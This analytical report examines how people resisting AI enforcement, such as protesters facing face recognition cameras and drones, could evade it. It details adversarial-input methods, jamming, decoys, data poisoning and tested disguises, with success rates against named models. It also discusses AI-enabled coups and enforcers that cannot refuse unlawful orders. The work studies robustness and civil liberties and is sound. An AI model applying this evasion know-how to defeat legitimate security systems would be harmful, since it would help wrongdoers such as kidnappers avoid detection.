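# Evasion by resisting populations: how robust AI enforcers would have to be

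## AI enforcement and the people who resist it

An AI enforcer is an AI system that finds, identifies, stops or punishes people with little or no human help. Many of the parts are already in use. *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance* (Tokson, 2025) describes Chinese patrol robots that scan passers-by for the faces of wanted people and follow a match until the police arrive, and other robots that fire a net to immobilise a suspect. Police in Chicago and New York run networks of thousands of cameras with software that sorts the footage by object and activity.

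Some people subject to AI enforcement will oppose it, learn how it works and change their behaviour to defeat it. Such a group is called a resisting population. How well an AI enforcer performs against one matters beyond ordinary policing because of an argument about what has limited the power of rulers so far.

### The people a ruler needs

Even dictators depend on soldiers to shoot, officials to process arrests and workers to keep the economy going, and any of them can refuse. In 2025 Forethought, a research institute that studies the consequences of advanced AI, published *AI-Enabled Coups* by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. The report argues that this dependence spreads power through society, and that human reluctance to carry out illegal or unethical orders has been a crucial check. Sufficiently advanced AI could do the work of soldiers and officials, and whoever controls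 it could make it loyal to a single person, who would then not need to win anyone over. Strikes and civil disobedience might lose their force, since AI could replace the people who stopped working.

In an AXRP interview, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson describes officers who seized power in Ghana and later handed it back because the country could not function without the cooperation of people who were fed up with them. He suggests that with capable enough AI, the officers might have replaced those people. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) applies the same reasoning to a dictator already in office, who could build a loyal police and army of drones and robots to put down uprisings.

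Past cases suggest that an army's refusal to repress protesters matters, though perhaps less than the argument needs. In *Mass Protests and the Military*, Croissant, Kuehn and Eschenauer (2018) collected forty cases between 1946 and 2014 in which a mostly peaceful movement demanded a dictator's departure, the police could not contain it, and the dictator's survival came to depend on the army. The army attacked the protesters on a large scale in 19 cases, shifted its loyalty in 15, sometimes just by staying in barracks, as in East Germany in 1989, and staged a coup in the other six. Only two of the 21 rulers whose armies did not defend them were still in office a year later, compared with seven of the 19 whose armies attacked. Part of that gap may reflect reverse causation, since generals have good reason to abandon a ruler who is already losing.

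In the same figures, 12 of the 19 rulers with obedient armies fell anyway, most often under pressure from inside their own coalition. This is awkward for the argument, because a robot army would not protect rulers from their own allies. Forethought answers that AI could replace the close allies too, but then the AI would have to do much more than police the streets.

Automating enforcement does not necessarily eliminate refusals to obey orders. When South Korea's president sent troops into the National Assembly in 2024, an opposition spokeswoman grabbed a soldier's rifle and asked if he wasn't ashamed, and he backed down. Tokson expects that shame would not stop a machine. Developers could still train machines to refuse unlawful orders, as Forethought recommends. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) leaves open whether AI systems that control dangerous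 weapons can permit human-style disobedience at all.

Davidson and his co-authors limit their argument to AI far more capable than anything available in April 2025, and several of the routes to power they describe require governments and armies to deploy it widely. They add that full automation is unnecessary, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions while everyone else stood by.

The premise that AI replacements for human enforcers would work against people who resist them gets less attention. One of the report's scenarios ends with thousands of small drones patrolling the capital and quashing any opposition, and it assumes that they would succeed. But even AI that surpasses top human experts can lack adversarial robustness, which is the ability to perform well when someone chooses its inputs to make it fail. Forethought itself warns that this kind of robustness may be fundamentally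 hard to achieve, and that a would-be dictator could therefore get around an AI system's safeguards. People resisting the dictator could exploit the same sort of weakness in the drones.

Holding a country down also takes longer than seizing it. According to Davidson, a military coup succeeds when everyone comes to expect it to, and a small force can create that expectation in a day. An AI enforcer has to maintain it for years, and a large march that visibly beats the enforcer would presumably weaken it a lot.

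### From the camera to the cell

Suppose a city bans a march from the railway station to the parliament, but the marchers plan to go ahead. The authorities have cameras along the route, drones, and orders to clear the avenue and detain the thirty organisers. To carry out those orders, an AI enforcer has to complete a series of separate operations.

| Link | At the march | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
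| Sense | Cameras and drones record the avenue | No usable picture arrives |
| Detect | A person detector, software that finds human figures without establishing who they are, marks each marcher | A marcher passes as background |
| Identify | Software compares faces or other traits with a watchlist, the stored set of wanted identities | No match, or the wrong one |
| Decide | Software selects a response: ignore, record, follow or stop | The alarm is false, or there are too many alarms |
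| Reach | A drone, robot or patrol gets to the person | The machine is lost, blocked or elsewhere |
| Sanction | The person suffers detention, force or a fine | More offenders than the system can handle |

Every link depends on stored data and training. The detector was trained on labelled pictures of people, and the watchlist was built from photographs. *SoK* (Wenger, Shan and colleagues, 2021), a survey of tools against face recognition, divides face recognition into five stages: collecting images, cropping and cleaning up the faces, training the network, building the reference database, and matching a new face against it. Training and database-building can be finished long before anyone leaves the station.

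Different orders use different links. Clearing the avenue is interdiction, which means physically stopping an act as it happens. The drones have to find people and reach them, but do not need their names. Fining the marchers a week later is deterrence, which means discouraging an act by punishing it afterwards. This requires names, but no drone has to reach anyone on the day. A mask may therefore prevent the fine without hindering the clearance.

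The Chinese robots that follow a suspect until officers arrive have automated every step in the chain before the arrest. The old human check remains only in the officer's ability to decline to make the arrest.

### How a chosen input crosses a threshold

Software represents a photograph as a list of numbers, one brightness value per pixel (three in a colour picture). A neural network multiplies these by other numbers, called weights, adds up the results, and passes the sums through further layers that do much the same. Training adjusts the weights over many labelled examples until the output is usually correct. In a person detector, the output is a score for each part of the picture. The operator sets a threshold, say 0.5, and the system counts any part that scores above it as a person.

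Face recognition uses a distance instead. As Wenger and colleagues explain, the network turns each face into a feature vector, a list of numbers that training has made similar for two photographs of the same person and dissimilar for two different people. The system then looks for the closest vector in its database and declares a match if

*d*(*F*(*x*), *v*) < *t*

where *x* is the face from the crowd, *F* the network, *v* the closest stored vector, *d* the distance between the two vectors and *t* the threshold. A looser threshold catches more of the thirty organisers. It also raises the false alarm rate, the share of people of no interest whom the system flags.

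Because the detector's decision depends on whether a score crosses a threshold, an opponent only has to push the score across it. An input chosen for that purpose is called adversarial. For example, a toy detector with a single layer takes a grey picture of 100 by 100 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1, and every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. It gives a marcher a score of 0.8. An opponent then darkens each pixel that has a positive weight by 0.004 and brightens each pixel that has a negative weight by the same amount. That is about one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels, too little for a human viewer to notice. Each change lowers the score by only 0.00004, but together the 10,000 changes lower it by 0.4. The score is now 0.4, and the detector classifies the marcher as background.

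Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the score by about 0.004, a hundred times less. Rain and blur are closer to the random case, so a system can do well in a benign test, where people are not trying to make it fail, and still be beaten by a determined opponent. Real networks are more complicated than a single sum, but for small changes to a given picture they often behave enough like one for the method to work.

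Marchers face two difficulties that the toy example leaves out. They cannot edit the camera's pixels, so they have to wear the pattern on a shirt or a pair of glasses, where it covers only part of the picture and changes with folds and shadows. They also rarely know the model's weights. Researchers call an attack white-box if its designer had access to the target model's internals and black-box if not. A black-box designer may have to rely on transfer, which means that an attack designed against one model also works against another. Wenger and colleagues counted thirty proposals, seven of which assumed white-box access, an assumption they call often unrealistic.

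### Where each kind of resistance strikes

Concealment is the most familiar kind of evasion, and it interferes with sensing, detection and identification. Marchers can keep their faces out of the camera's view, stop the software from detecting a face or body, or let it detect the face but prevent a correct match. In late 2020 a Chinese artist used a map of street cameras to guide people past them, showing them how to turn their heads and bodies out of view. Marchers benefit most when the system fails at an early stage because, as *Can we still avoid automatic face detection?* (2016) points out, a recognition system can't get any information from a face it cannot detect. Concealment takes constant effort, since a disguise works only while it is worn and cameras may also cover the way home.

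Jamming and damage target the machines themselves. Protesters in Hong Kong shone lasers at cameras, and people elsewhere have covered lenses with fabric or stickers. Strictly, jamming means blocking or drowning out the radio signals that a machine uses for control, video or navigation. A drone that depends on those signals may become unable to sense people or reach them. These methods are conspicuous because an operator who loses a video feed knows that something is wrong, whereas a patterned shirt that defeats detection leaves no trace on the screen.

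Decoys and false reports give the enforcer too much to look at. A decoy is a false target meant to draw the system's attention or force, and a dozen invented tip-offs about a gathering across the river can have a similar effect. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) describes a related tactic, the denial-of-information attack, in which bots flood a channel with noise until real information becomes hard to find. These tactics make it harder for the enforcer to decide where to act and to reach the right place, since a drone sent across the river can't also cover the avenue.

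Data poisoning, which is done before a march, means putting false or altered material into the data that a system learns from or uses for comparison. According to Wenger and colleagues, corrupting the training of a face recognition network generally requires controlling much of the training data, which no single marcher could do. An individual can, however, alter their own photographs before posting them, so that the database stores a misleading vector. But one unaltered picture can be enough to undo this protection, and the state often has one. The FBI can search the faces of nearly 200 million US residents, largely through driving-licence photographs.

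Open mass defiance strains an enforcement system's capacity to reach and punish people, even when it can identify them. If a hundred thousand people march with bare faces, the system may detect and identify every one of them correctly, but the city has only so many drones and cells. Crowds have traditionally also affected the people sent to stop them. In Tunisia in 2011, soldiers climbed out of their armoured vehicles and posed for pictures with the demonstrators. Where machines act alone and cannot refuse orders, that effect disappears and the crowd has only its numbers. Numbers count for less against a ruler who is prepared to kill protesters rather than jail them, because cell space no longer limits enforcement.

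### Dissidents, criminals and the law

Anyone can use all of these methods. *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Albert, Penney and colleagues, 2020) observes that a face recognition system cannot distinguish a masked protester from a masked bank robber. Police also use face recognition to look for lost children and wanted criminals, so a tool that hides a protest organiser will hide a kidnapper equally well.

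The enforcement may be lawful or unlawful. A court might have upheld the ban on the march because of a credible bomb threat, or a ruler might have imposed it because the march was going to be large, but the cameras and drones would do the same things in either case. Democracies use such tools too. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) examines, among other systems, licence-plate readers in a liberal democracy and vans with live face recognition in an electoral democracy. Lawful enforcement can also be abused. Tokson points out that pervasive surveillance could give American police grounds to arrest almost anybody for something minor, such as jaywalking, which would let officials pick out their opponents while staying within their formal powers.

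Robustness can therefore be good or bad, depending on whom the software is used against. When a company makes its software harder for bank robbers to evade, it also makes it harder for protesters to evade. Albert and colleagues want vendors to refuse that work where human rights are at risk, such as when protesters are resisting face recognition under an authoritarian government.

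## Defining the population the system must withstand

To judge whether face recognition cameras would find the thirty organisers on the avenue, an assessor could start with a field trial by the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute. Mansfield (2023) reports the results in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*. The people in the trial were cooperating, and the software used by police in London and South Wales identified 89% of watchlist subjects. With a watchlist of 10,000 photographs, it falsely flagged about 0.017% of passers-by, or one in 6,000.

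### What the police trials measured

In the summer of 2022, Mansfield sent 405 hired extras and police cadets into the crowds on five days when police were using facial recognition, four in central London and one in Cardiff. Each person walked past the cameras about ten times and scanned a barcode after each pass. Mansfield then replayed the video against a watchlist of the walkers' photographs and 178,000 custody pictures. At the default similarity threshold of 0.6, the software recognised the walker on 89% of about 4,000 passes. The figure was 85% before Mansfield relaxed the settings for how clear a face had to be for the software to process it.

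To count false alarms, Mansfield ran the video with the walkers' photographs left off the list, so that any match to a walker was a mistake. Twelve of the 4,000 passes produced a false alarm, or 0.30%. The published rate of 0.017% is for a list of 10,000, which is 17.8 times shorter than the one in the test, and comes from dividing 0.30% by 17.8. It depends on twelve mistakes involving seven people, and on the reasonable assumption that false alarms grow in proportion to the length of the list. On the busiest day, about 38,000 people walked towards the cameras, so this rate would mean six or seven false alarms, which a few officers could check.

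The walkers had instructions to pass through the cameras' field of view without looking down at their phones or bunching together. They could wear hats and sunglasses, as many shoppers did, but the study did not test face masks. Mansfield acknowledges in a footnote that some people in a real crowd will not show their faces, by accident or on purpose, and explains that the study was about the faces the system processed. The report's glossary defines a "recognition opportunity" as a pass with the face visible to the camera, so someone who hides their face completely does not lower the identification rate, because their pass doesn't count.

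Other conditions also favoured the software. The watchlist photographs of the walkers were posed, sharp and at most a day or two old. A shopping street is also usually less crowded than a march, and the software did worse in crowds. It identified 91% of walkers when up to 70 people a minute were coming towards the camera and 85% when there were more. On the most crowded day it found only 77% of walkers shorter than 170 cm, probably because taller people blocked the view.

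The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) used the same 2022 video to test a different company's software. It again reports 89%, with 0.017% false alarms for a list of 18,000, but because the video was the same, this isn't independent confirmation of the earlier result. Corsight's software did much worse when Cambridge researchers tested it on the street for Essex Police in 2025. In that test, 188 actors walked past cameras on marked police vans in Chelmsford, as Wilding and Booth describe in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*. At a threshold of 55, the setting that produced the laboratory's 89%, the system identified 50.7% of those on the watchlist, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*.

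The press accounts mention no attempt by the actors to hide, so the gap of nearly forty percentage points apparently arose without evasion. Camera position, lighting and software version may all have contributed, and Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) notes that both studies found an effect of environmental conditions.

Figures from ordinary police use are even less informative about misses. Essex Police had earlier reported a single false alert in more than 383,000 match attempts, but the system could have missed half the watchlist and still produced that figure. Police in Western Australia scanned 1.38 million faces over five months and reported 122 arrests and nine incorrect alerts, according to Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial* (2026), though a civil liberties group disputes how they calculated the error rate. *London expands LFR despite weak results from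 rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that police scanned more than 500,000 faces on London's railways and got one false match and no arrests directly from the system. Without planted walkers, nobody can tell whether hardly any wanted people took those trains or the software missed them.

### One success and many

Even if the 89% identification rate is accurate, a system ordered to find all thirty organisers would probably miss at least one. If each organiser passes one camera and the misses are independent, the chance of identifying all thirty is 0.89^30, or about 3%.

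More cameras should help, but how much depends on whether misses are due to chance. If misses are independent, an organiser would slip past three cameras, each with an 89% chance of identifying them, about once in 750 attempts. But many of the misses in Mansfield's data seem not to have been due to chance. For walkers over 20, the average identification rate was 90%, and individual rates had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. Ten independent passes each would produce a standard deviation of only about 9 or 10 points. Some walkers seem to have been missed repeatedly, perhaps because they were short or came on a crowded day.

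Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, found a similar pattern in general-purpose AI models. They wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, in groups of four close variants, and asked each of 18 models every question six times. From the results they estimated how often a model would answer all four variants correctly four times each, which takes sixteen correct answers in a row. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 85.8% on the stricter measure. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 91% to 63%.

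These drops are smaller than random errors would produce. If a model were right 97% of the time and its errors were scattered at random, it would get all sixteen attempts right only 61% of the time. The models did better because their errors were concentrated on certain questions. On average, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on every run. Different models also tended to fail on the same question. In one group of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, while the other three variants caused almost no trouble. A recurring failure that many models share is far more useful to an opponent than an occasional slip, because the opponent can find it once and use it repeatedly.

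Errors of visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers, and partly hidden or overlapping objects were a recurring cause. Extra reasoning did little to reduce these errors. When Gemini 4 Carbon moved from low to high reasoning effort, its consistency score rose by 42 points on mathematical and symbolic questions and by 3 points on vision questions.

Kelly and colleagues did not test face recognition. They also kept only questions that at least one model had already answered incorrectly, so their error rates would overstate those for ordinary scenes. The results bear most directly on an AI enforcer that uses a general-purpose model to interpret camera footage. Such a model could describe the avenue correctly almost every time and still have a few blind spots that more reasoning would not remove.

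### Choosing the opponent

The number of people who evade matters less than which people they are. Suppose a mask cuts the chance of identification from 89% to 30% (an invented figure; experiments with real disguises come later). If one marcher in twenty wears a mask, and the organisers are no more likely to wear one than anyone else, the system still identifies about 86% of the organisers. If all thirty organisers wear masks, it identifies about nine of them, compared with about 27 if none did, even though almost everyone in the crowd is bare-faced. People on a watchlist have the most to gain from hiding, so an average over the crowd will usually overstate how well the system identifies them.

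The number of protesters who use such countermeasures is hard to estimate. Neither of the National Physical Laboratory's reports includes a count of passers-by who were avoiding the cameras, and a count of shoppers would not apply to a banned march anyway. The assessor has to assume what share of protesters use countermeasures and test how much the answer changes as that share varies.

The marchers' knowledge is easier to establish, at least in Britain. The vans are marked, Essex Police publishes its threshold, and the National Physical Laboratory has published the software's name and version with a table of identification rates at different thresholds. A secret police force would disclose less, although staff can leak information and equipment can be stolen. Cryptographers usually assume that the enemy knows everything about a system except the key. That is a sensible worst case here too,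 but an assessor who tests only against it may reject a system that would withstand most real crowds, since few marchers will ever have access to the model's internals.

People who can experiment need less knowledge. Someone with a copy of the software can try hundreds of disguises in private and keep the one that works. Marchers who can only experiment during a march learn much more slowly, particularly if the result is a fine that arrives a week later. A failed attempt may also put them in jail. They can partly make up for this by coordinating. A thousand people who compare notes afterward have a thousand results to learn from, and they can also agree to dress alike.

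Skill and money do not have to be widespread either. A specialist may need months to find a pattern that defeats a detector, but others can then copy it with a printer. If the design costs £50,000 to develop and each shirt costs £20, a single user pays £50,020, while 5,000 users pay £30 each. The assessor should therefore consider the most capable person willing to help the marchers, rather than the average marcher. That person may live abroad and risk nothing. However, copies may be badly printed, and the design may not work against the model the police use. The police can also get a shirt as easily as anyone else and adapt to it.

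### What evasion costs

If copying is so cheap, one might expect everybody to do it. Whether they do depends on what each person gains and pays, which is the subject of strategic classification, the study of people who change their features in response to a rule that judges them. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, model it as a game with two players. The Jury chooses a classifier *f*. The Contestant, who starts with features *x*, learns the rule and may change the features to Δ(*x*) before the Jury applies it. The Contestant's payoff is

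*f*(Δ(*x*)) − *c*(*x*, Δ(*x*))

where *f* is +1 for a good outcome and −1 for a bad one, and *c* is the cost of the change. Moving from the bad outcome to the good one is worth 2, so the Contestant makes the change only if it costs less than 2.

For example, suppose a system flags anyone whose similarity to a watchlist photograph is 0.60 or more. An organiser scores 0.75 with a bare face, and each 0.01 reduction in the score costs 0.1 in money and discomfort. Getting down to 0.59 costs 1.6, so the payoff is 1 − 1.6 = −0.6. This is better than the −1 for doing nothing, so the organiser wears the disguise and gets through. If the authorities anticipate this and lower the threshold to 0.55, the organiser has to reach 0.54, which costs 2.1. The payoff would be −1.1, which is worse than −1, so the organiser goes bare-faced and the system flags them.

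The main lesson of the model is that a rule should allow for the changes people will make in response to it. Hardt and colleagues give efficient algorithms for finding a rule close to the best possible one when the cost function belongs to a class they call separable. For cost functions in general, the problem is intractable. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that even a locally optimal rule cannot be found efficiently, unless two classes of problem that most theorists believe are different turn out to be the same.

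Lowering the threshold also causes more false alarms. In Mansfield's trial, going from 0.60 to 0.56 raised false alarms against the full watchlist from 0.25% to 1.15%. Two-thirds of the people falsely matched at 0.56 were Black, though Black walkers made up less than a third of the passes. The lower threshold also stops working if a copied design cuts the organiser's cost to 0.02 per step, because reaching 0.54 then costs only 0.42 and the disguise is worthwhile again.

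The same reasoning explains why most marchers may not bother with a mask. Suppose the fine for marching is £500. A mask that cuts an organiser's chance of identification from 89% to 30% saves £295 on average. An ordinary marcher who isn't on the watchlist faces only the 0.017% risk of a false match, so even a perfect mask would save about nine pence, far too little to justify wearing one on a hot afternoon.

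Ordinary marchers could still protect the organisers by wearing masks themselves, because a mask attracts attention when few people wear one. Suppose the police fine mask-wearers another £500 but can stop only fifty of them. If a hundred people wear masks, each has an even chance of being fined, so the expected fine is £250. The mask and its discomfort add £50, and the total of £300 is slightly more than an organiser would save. If 5,000 people wear masks, the expected fine falls to £5 and the organisers would wear theirs. But each ordinary marcher who wears a mask bears the discomfort and adds almost nothing to the protection, and they would benefit from everyone else's masks without wearing one. This free-riding can keep a crowd unmasked even when most of its members would prefer that everyone wore a mask.

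Uptake of evasion can change quickly when enforcement changes. If the authorities replace the watchlist with a database of every driving-licence photograph and fine everyone they recognise, ordinary marchers have as much reason to hide as the organisers had. A system that performs well against a list of thirty may therefore provoke much more evasion if its operator extends it to the whole crowd. Higher penalties for marching also encourage evasion, as long as people still turn up, while penalties for wearing a mask discourage it.

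Marchers differ from the Contestant in Hardt's model, who knows the rule exactly, calculates correctly and acts alone. They know the rule roughly, copy their friends, and may wear a mask out of solidarity even when it does not benefit them personally. The model is therefore better for predicting whether mask-wearing will rise or fall than for predicting how many people will wear masks.

### Three populations

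An assessor can't test every combination of these choices, but three profiles cover much of the range. The shares in them are assumptions.

| | Casual | Organised | Expert-backed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who evades | A few marchers in a hundred, including some on the watchlist | Nearly everyone on the watchlist and perhaps a third of the crowd | As in the organised profile |
| Knowledge | That there are cameras | Camera positions, the supplier's name, how police usually respond | The model itself or a close copy |
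| Means | Hats, scarves, a lowered head | Shared funds, bought equipment, agreed clothing | Designs by specialists, in cheap copies |
| Feedback | Rumour and personal luck | Reports pooled after each march | Private trials on a copy, plus pooled reports |
| Coordination | None | Planned before the march and adjusted during it | The same, with specialists revising the designs |
| Risk they accept | A small fine | Arrest | Arrest for marchers, perhaps none for specialists abroad |

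The actors in Chelmsford fit none of these profiles, because they were not resisting. Their 50.7% figure is closer to a baseline, which even the casual population would probably lower.

A population needs trust and practice to move from casual to organised evasion, and police can disrupt that move by arresting the organisers. The move from organised to expert-backed evasion can be much faster, since it may need only one capable sympathiser and a file anyone can download. Test results against the organised profile can therefore be out of date by the next march.

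## Testing face recognition against masks, makeup and disguises

To name an organiser on the avenue, face recognition software has to detect the face, align it, compute its feature vector and match that vector to a known face. Alignment locates the eyes, nose and mouth and turns the face to a standard frontal view.

Disguises interfere with different steps of face recognition. Light shone at a camera, or makeup that disrupts the usual pattern of light and dark areas, can prevent detection. Goggles hide landmarks used for alignment. A mask or patterned scarf may leave the face detectable but move its feature vector further from that of the wearer's stored photograph. The length of the watchlist and the match threshold determine how much the vector can change before the system no longer identifies the wearer.

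When matching fails, the software may return no name or somebody else's. Either result spares the organiser a fine, though a wrong name may mean an innocent person is fined instead. Unless the disguise has spoiled the picture itself, the authorities can store the footage and run it through better software later.

### Makeup for an old detector

The best-known attempt to defeat face detection with makeup no longer works. *CV Dazzle* describes Harvey's 2010 master's project, which used bold makeup and hairstyles against Viola-Jones, then the standard face detector. Viola-Jones checks each part of a picture in 20 to 25 stages for the light and dark areas that a face normally has, such as dark eye sockets on either side of a lighter nose. Harvey's designs reversed some of those areas. In posed photographs, all of the first five designs defeated the three frontal versions of the detector, and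 four also defeated the version for faces in profile.

Security companies replaced Viola-Jones with neural networks between about 2013 and 2016, and Harvey has advised against using the five designs since 2016. Harvey made two more in 2020 for use against neural networks, but the published results cover only the first five. When journalists report that CV Dazzle failed for them, Harvey usually replies that they tried an old pattern on a new algorithm, and suggests dismissing any article that doesn't name the algorithm. The same rule would be useful to an assessor, because a disguise's success rate means little without the name and date of the software it was tested against.

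### Seven disguises on 39 people

Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues (2026), in *Design-driven Deception of Face Recognition*, studied what people with no knowledge of the software could achieve. They asked six product designers to imagine things to wear that would prevent recognition, without discussing how recognition works. The designers produced 120 ideas in two hours. The researchers merged these into 50, mocked up most of them and tested them on themselves in spring 2021. They counted a mock-up as a success only if it defeated every combination of software and camera, and 19 ideas passed. Masks and false noses failed when they left the eyes and the bridge of the nose visible. Most of the makeup also failed.

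The team used the successes to develop seven disguises that volunteers could wear comfortably. Three were snoods (tubes of thin fabric pulled up over the face) printed with lines, crosses or blobs. The other four were safety goggles, glasses that shone light towards the camera, and two hats that shone light on the wearer's face.

In a first trial, 14 white volunteers walked through a hall with a camera high in one corner, along an unevenly lit corridor, and up to a camera at face height, as at a passport gate. At the gate, both programs tested identified every bare-faced volunteer. In the hall, the better program identified more than 70% of volunteers in only two of eleven conditions, one of which was the bare face. The researchers ran their main trial at the gate because conditions there were the most favorable for the software, so identification rates from a camera on a lamp post would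 probably be lower than those reported below.

Thirty-nine people took part in the main trial in July 2023: 22 white, nine Indian and eight Nigerian. Each walked towards the camera eleven times, once bare-faced and ten times in a disguise, with the light-emitting disguises switched both on and off. The researchers ran the 429 clips through 54 configurations of open-source software, combining six recognition models, three face detectors and three ways of measuring the distance between vectors. The software compared two frames per second with a database containing one good photograph of each volunteer, and the name that came up most often counted as its answer for the clip.

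Petrelli and colleagues reported the most successful of the 54 configurations separately for each disguise. For white participants, the best configuration for bare faces identified everyone, while the best one for the line-patterned snood identified 18% of its wearers. Reporting the results this way makes the software look more effective than it would be in police use, because a force has to choose one configuration before it knows what people will wear. Several configurations identified nobody in a snood.

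In January 2024 the team tried three newer recognition models on the same recordings, so only the software had changed. The best result for the line-patterned snood rose from 18% to 76%.

| White participants correctly identified | 2023 software, best configuration | 2024 software, best configuration | One 2024 configuration, 39 people on list | Same configuration, about 3,000 on list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
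| Bare face | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Snood with crosses | 48% | 95% | 95% | 68% |
| Snood with blobs | 33% | 90% | 71% | 30% |
| Snood with lines | 18% | 76% | 62% | 20% |
| Goggles | 40% | 68% | 50% | 24% |
| Glasses, lit | 59% | 73% | 55% | 57% |
| Hat with white light | 55% | 45% | 32% | 24% |
| Hat with coloured light | 68% | 76% | 57% | 65% |

Face detection improved, and so did the steps that follow it. In the line-snood clips, the best 2023 configuration detected only 42 faces, while the best 2024 configuration detected 361, almost as many as in the bare-faced clips. With the crosses, the best 2023 configuration already detected 378 faces but identified only 48% of the wearers, so the later rise to 95% must have come from better feature extraction and matching.

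No developer had trained software on these snoods, but the most successful newer model, QMagFace, still worked on them because it gives more weight to the clearer parts of poor images. If the authorities had kept the video, a marcher who evaded recognition in 2023 could have been fined in 2024. A disguise therefore has to withstand future software as well if enforcement aims to deter people, but only the software running that day if the aim is to clear the avenue.

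Goggles lost much less of their effect between the 2023 and 2024 software than the line-patterned snood did. Petrelli and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the results of one leading configuration from each year. The snood cut the odds of a correct identification to about a twentieth of the bare-faced odds in 2023 and about a quarter in 2024, while goggles cut them to about a quarter in both years. The software's best result against the hat with white light got worse, falling from 55% to 45%.

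### A longer watchlist

A watchlist of 39 names is very short, so the researchers added 3,000 faces from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a public collection of press photographs. This time they tested only one configuration, built on QMagFace. With the larger watchlist, the share of white participants identified while wearing the line-patterned snood fell from 62% to 20%, or from roughly thirteen people to four. For bare faces, it fell only from 100% to 95%.

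The difference arises in matching. A covered face gives the software less information about the person, so the face's vector usually lies further from that of the person's stored photograph. On a list of 39 people, that photograph may still be the closest, because few others are near. Each person added to the list makes it more likely that someone else's photograph is closer.

A disguise can look almost useless in a test with a short list of photographs, even if it would work very well against a long list. Suppose a random stranger's photograph has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being closer to the covered face than the wearer's own photograph. With 38 strangers on the list, the wearer's photograph is still the closest with probability 0.999^38, or 96%. With 3,038 strangers, that probability falls to 5%. If the chance for a bare face is 1 in 100,000, the wearer's photograph is the closest 99.96%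 of the time with 38 strangers and 97% of the time with 3,038.

This example predicts a large difference between adding 1,000 faces and adding 3,000 (35% against 5%), but Petrelli and colleagues found no statistically significant difference. Perhaps a few wearers remain recognisable however long the list is, while most of the others stop being recognised as soon as any faces are added. The sample was also so small that the study could have missed a moderate further decline. Extrapolating from 3,000 names to a national database of driving-licence photographs would be risky.

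Identification improved slightly for some disguises when the list grew, which can happen because each frame votes for a name and the name with the most votes is chosen. Suppose that five frames out of ten match a wrong name and four match the right one. If a stranger is added to the list and two of those five frames match the stranger instead, the right name has the most votes.

Police software usually reports a match only when the similarity score passes a threshold, so many covered faces would produce no alert instead of a wrong name. An operator who adds names to the watchlist has to raise the threshold to keep the number of false alarms steady. The scores of marchers with partly covered faces will be the first to fall below it.

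Storing more pictures of each person doesn't necessarily help. When the researchers added four frames from each volunteer's bare-faced video to the original database, accuracy on bare faces fell by about 20%. They suspect the extra pictures brought different people's vectors closer together.

### Whose face, and whose name

In the fixed 2024 configuration with 39 people on the list, switching on the white light in the hat cut identification of white participants from 86% to 32%, while identification of black participants stayed at 75%. Petrelli and colleagues think bright light washes out features on pale skin and makes them easier to see on dark skin.

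Lengthening the watchlist barely affected identification of Indian participants in the line-patterned snood, which fell from 78% to 75%. The added press photographs show mostly white people, so they probably supplied more lookalikes for white participants than for Indian ones. This can't be the whole explanation, because identification of Indian participants in goggles fell from 67% to 11%. The group had nine people, so each accounts for eleven percentage points. The best 2024 configuration identified 62% of black participants in the line-patterned snood, and the fixed one identified none.

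Disguises also created risks for people who were not wearing them. In 2023, the software's most frequent wrong match was one bearded Indian man. It misidentified bare-faced white participants as him 55 times and disguised white participants as him about 950 times. Most of that increase reflects the larger number of disguised walks, ten for every bare-faced one, but the rate per walk still rose by about 70%. If an AI enforcer issued fines without a human check, a man like him could be fined for offences committed by several masked strangers.

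Some of the trial's limitations favoured the disguises, and others favoured the software. Petrelli and colleagues used only open-source software, so that images of the volunteers' faces never left the researchers' computer, and they acknowledge that commercial systems perform better. They also weakened some of the light-emitting disguises for comfort, which they later called a mistake. Those disguises might have been considerably more effective in their original form. The software also benefited from a camera at face height, a database photograph taken the same day and volunteers who walked alone, none of which it would have on a crowded avenue.

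### Painted faces on a screen and in a room

Disguises designed with knowledge of the software might work better than those based on guesswork. Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adversarial Camouflage* at the University of Luxembourg, with funding from the country's army. They wanted a single painted pattern that would work on any face and against models its designer had never seen.

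The researchers began with random stripes or chevrons and used a program to overlay them on photographs of 1,680 people. The program measured how similar each painted face was to an unaltered picture of the same person, then adjusted the pattern's widths, angles and colours to reduce the similarity. The researchers repeated this with four recognition models in turn and tested the best patterns on ten, so the attack was black-box for most of the ten.

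For a more realistic test before using real paint, the researchers asked an image generator to apply the patterns to 92 photographs of 32 people. With the most effective pattern, the ten models recognised an average of 26% of matching pairs. The researchers then had the patterns painted on 20 volunteers and took 1,120 photographs in five poses and at two distances, with and without the volunteers' own glasses. Average accuracy with the same pattern was 80%, compared with 95% for a random pattern and 99.5% for no paint.

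The three patterns ranked in the same order on real faces as in the simulation, but the differences between them were much smaller. In the simulation, a striped pattern in a restricted range of colours left accuracy at 69%, 43 points higher than the most effective pattern at evading recognition. On real faces it left accuracy at 83%, less than three points higher.

Simulated results could lead an assessor to choose the worse of two models. IResNet100, the largest of the conventional networks, was among the weakest in the simulation, with 12% accuracy against the best pattern, but it scored 95% on painted volunteers. One version of the older FaceNet model scored 16% in the simulation and 49% on the volunteers.

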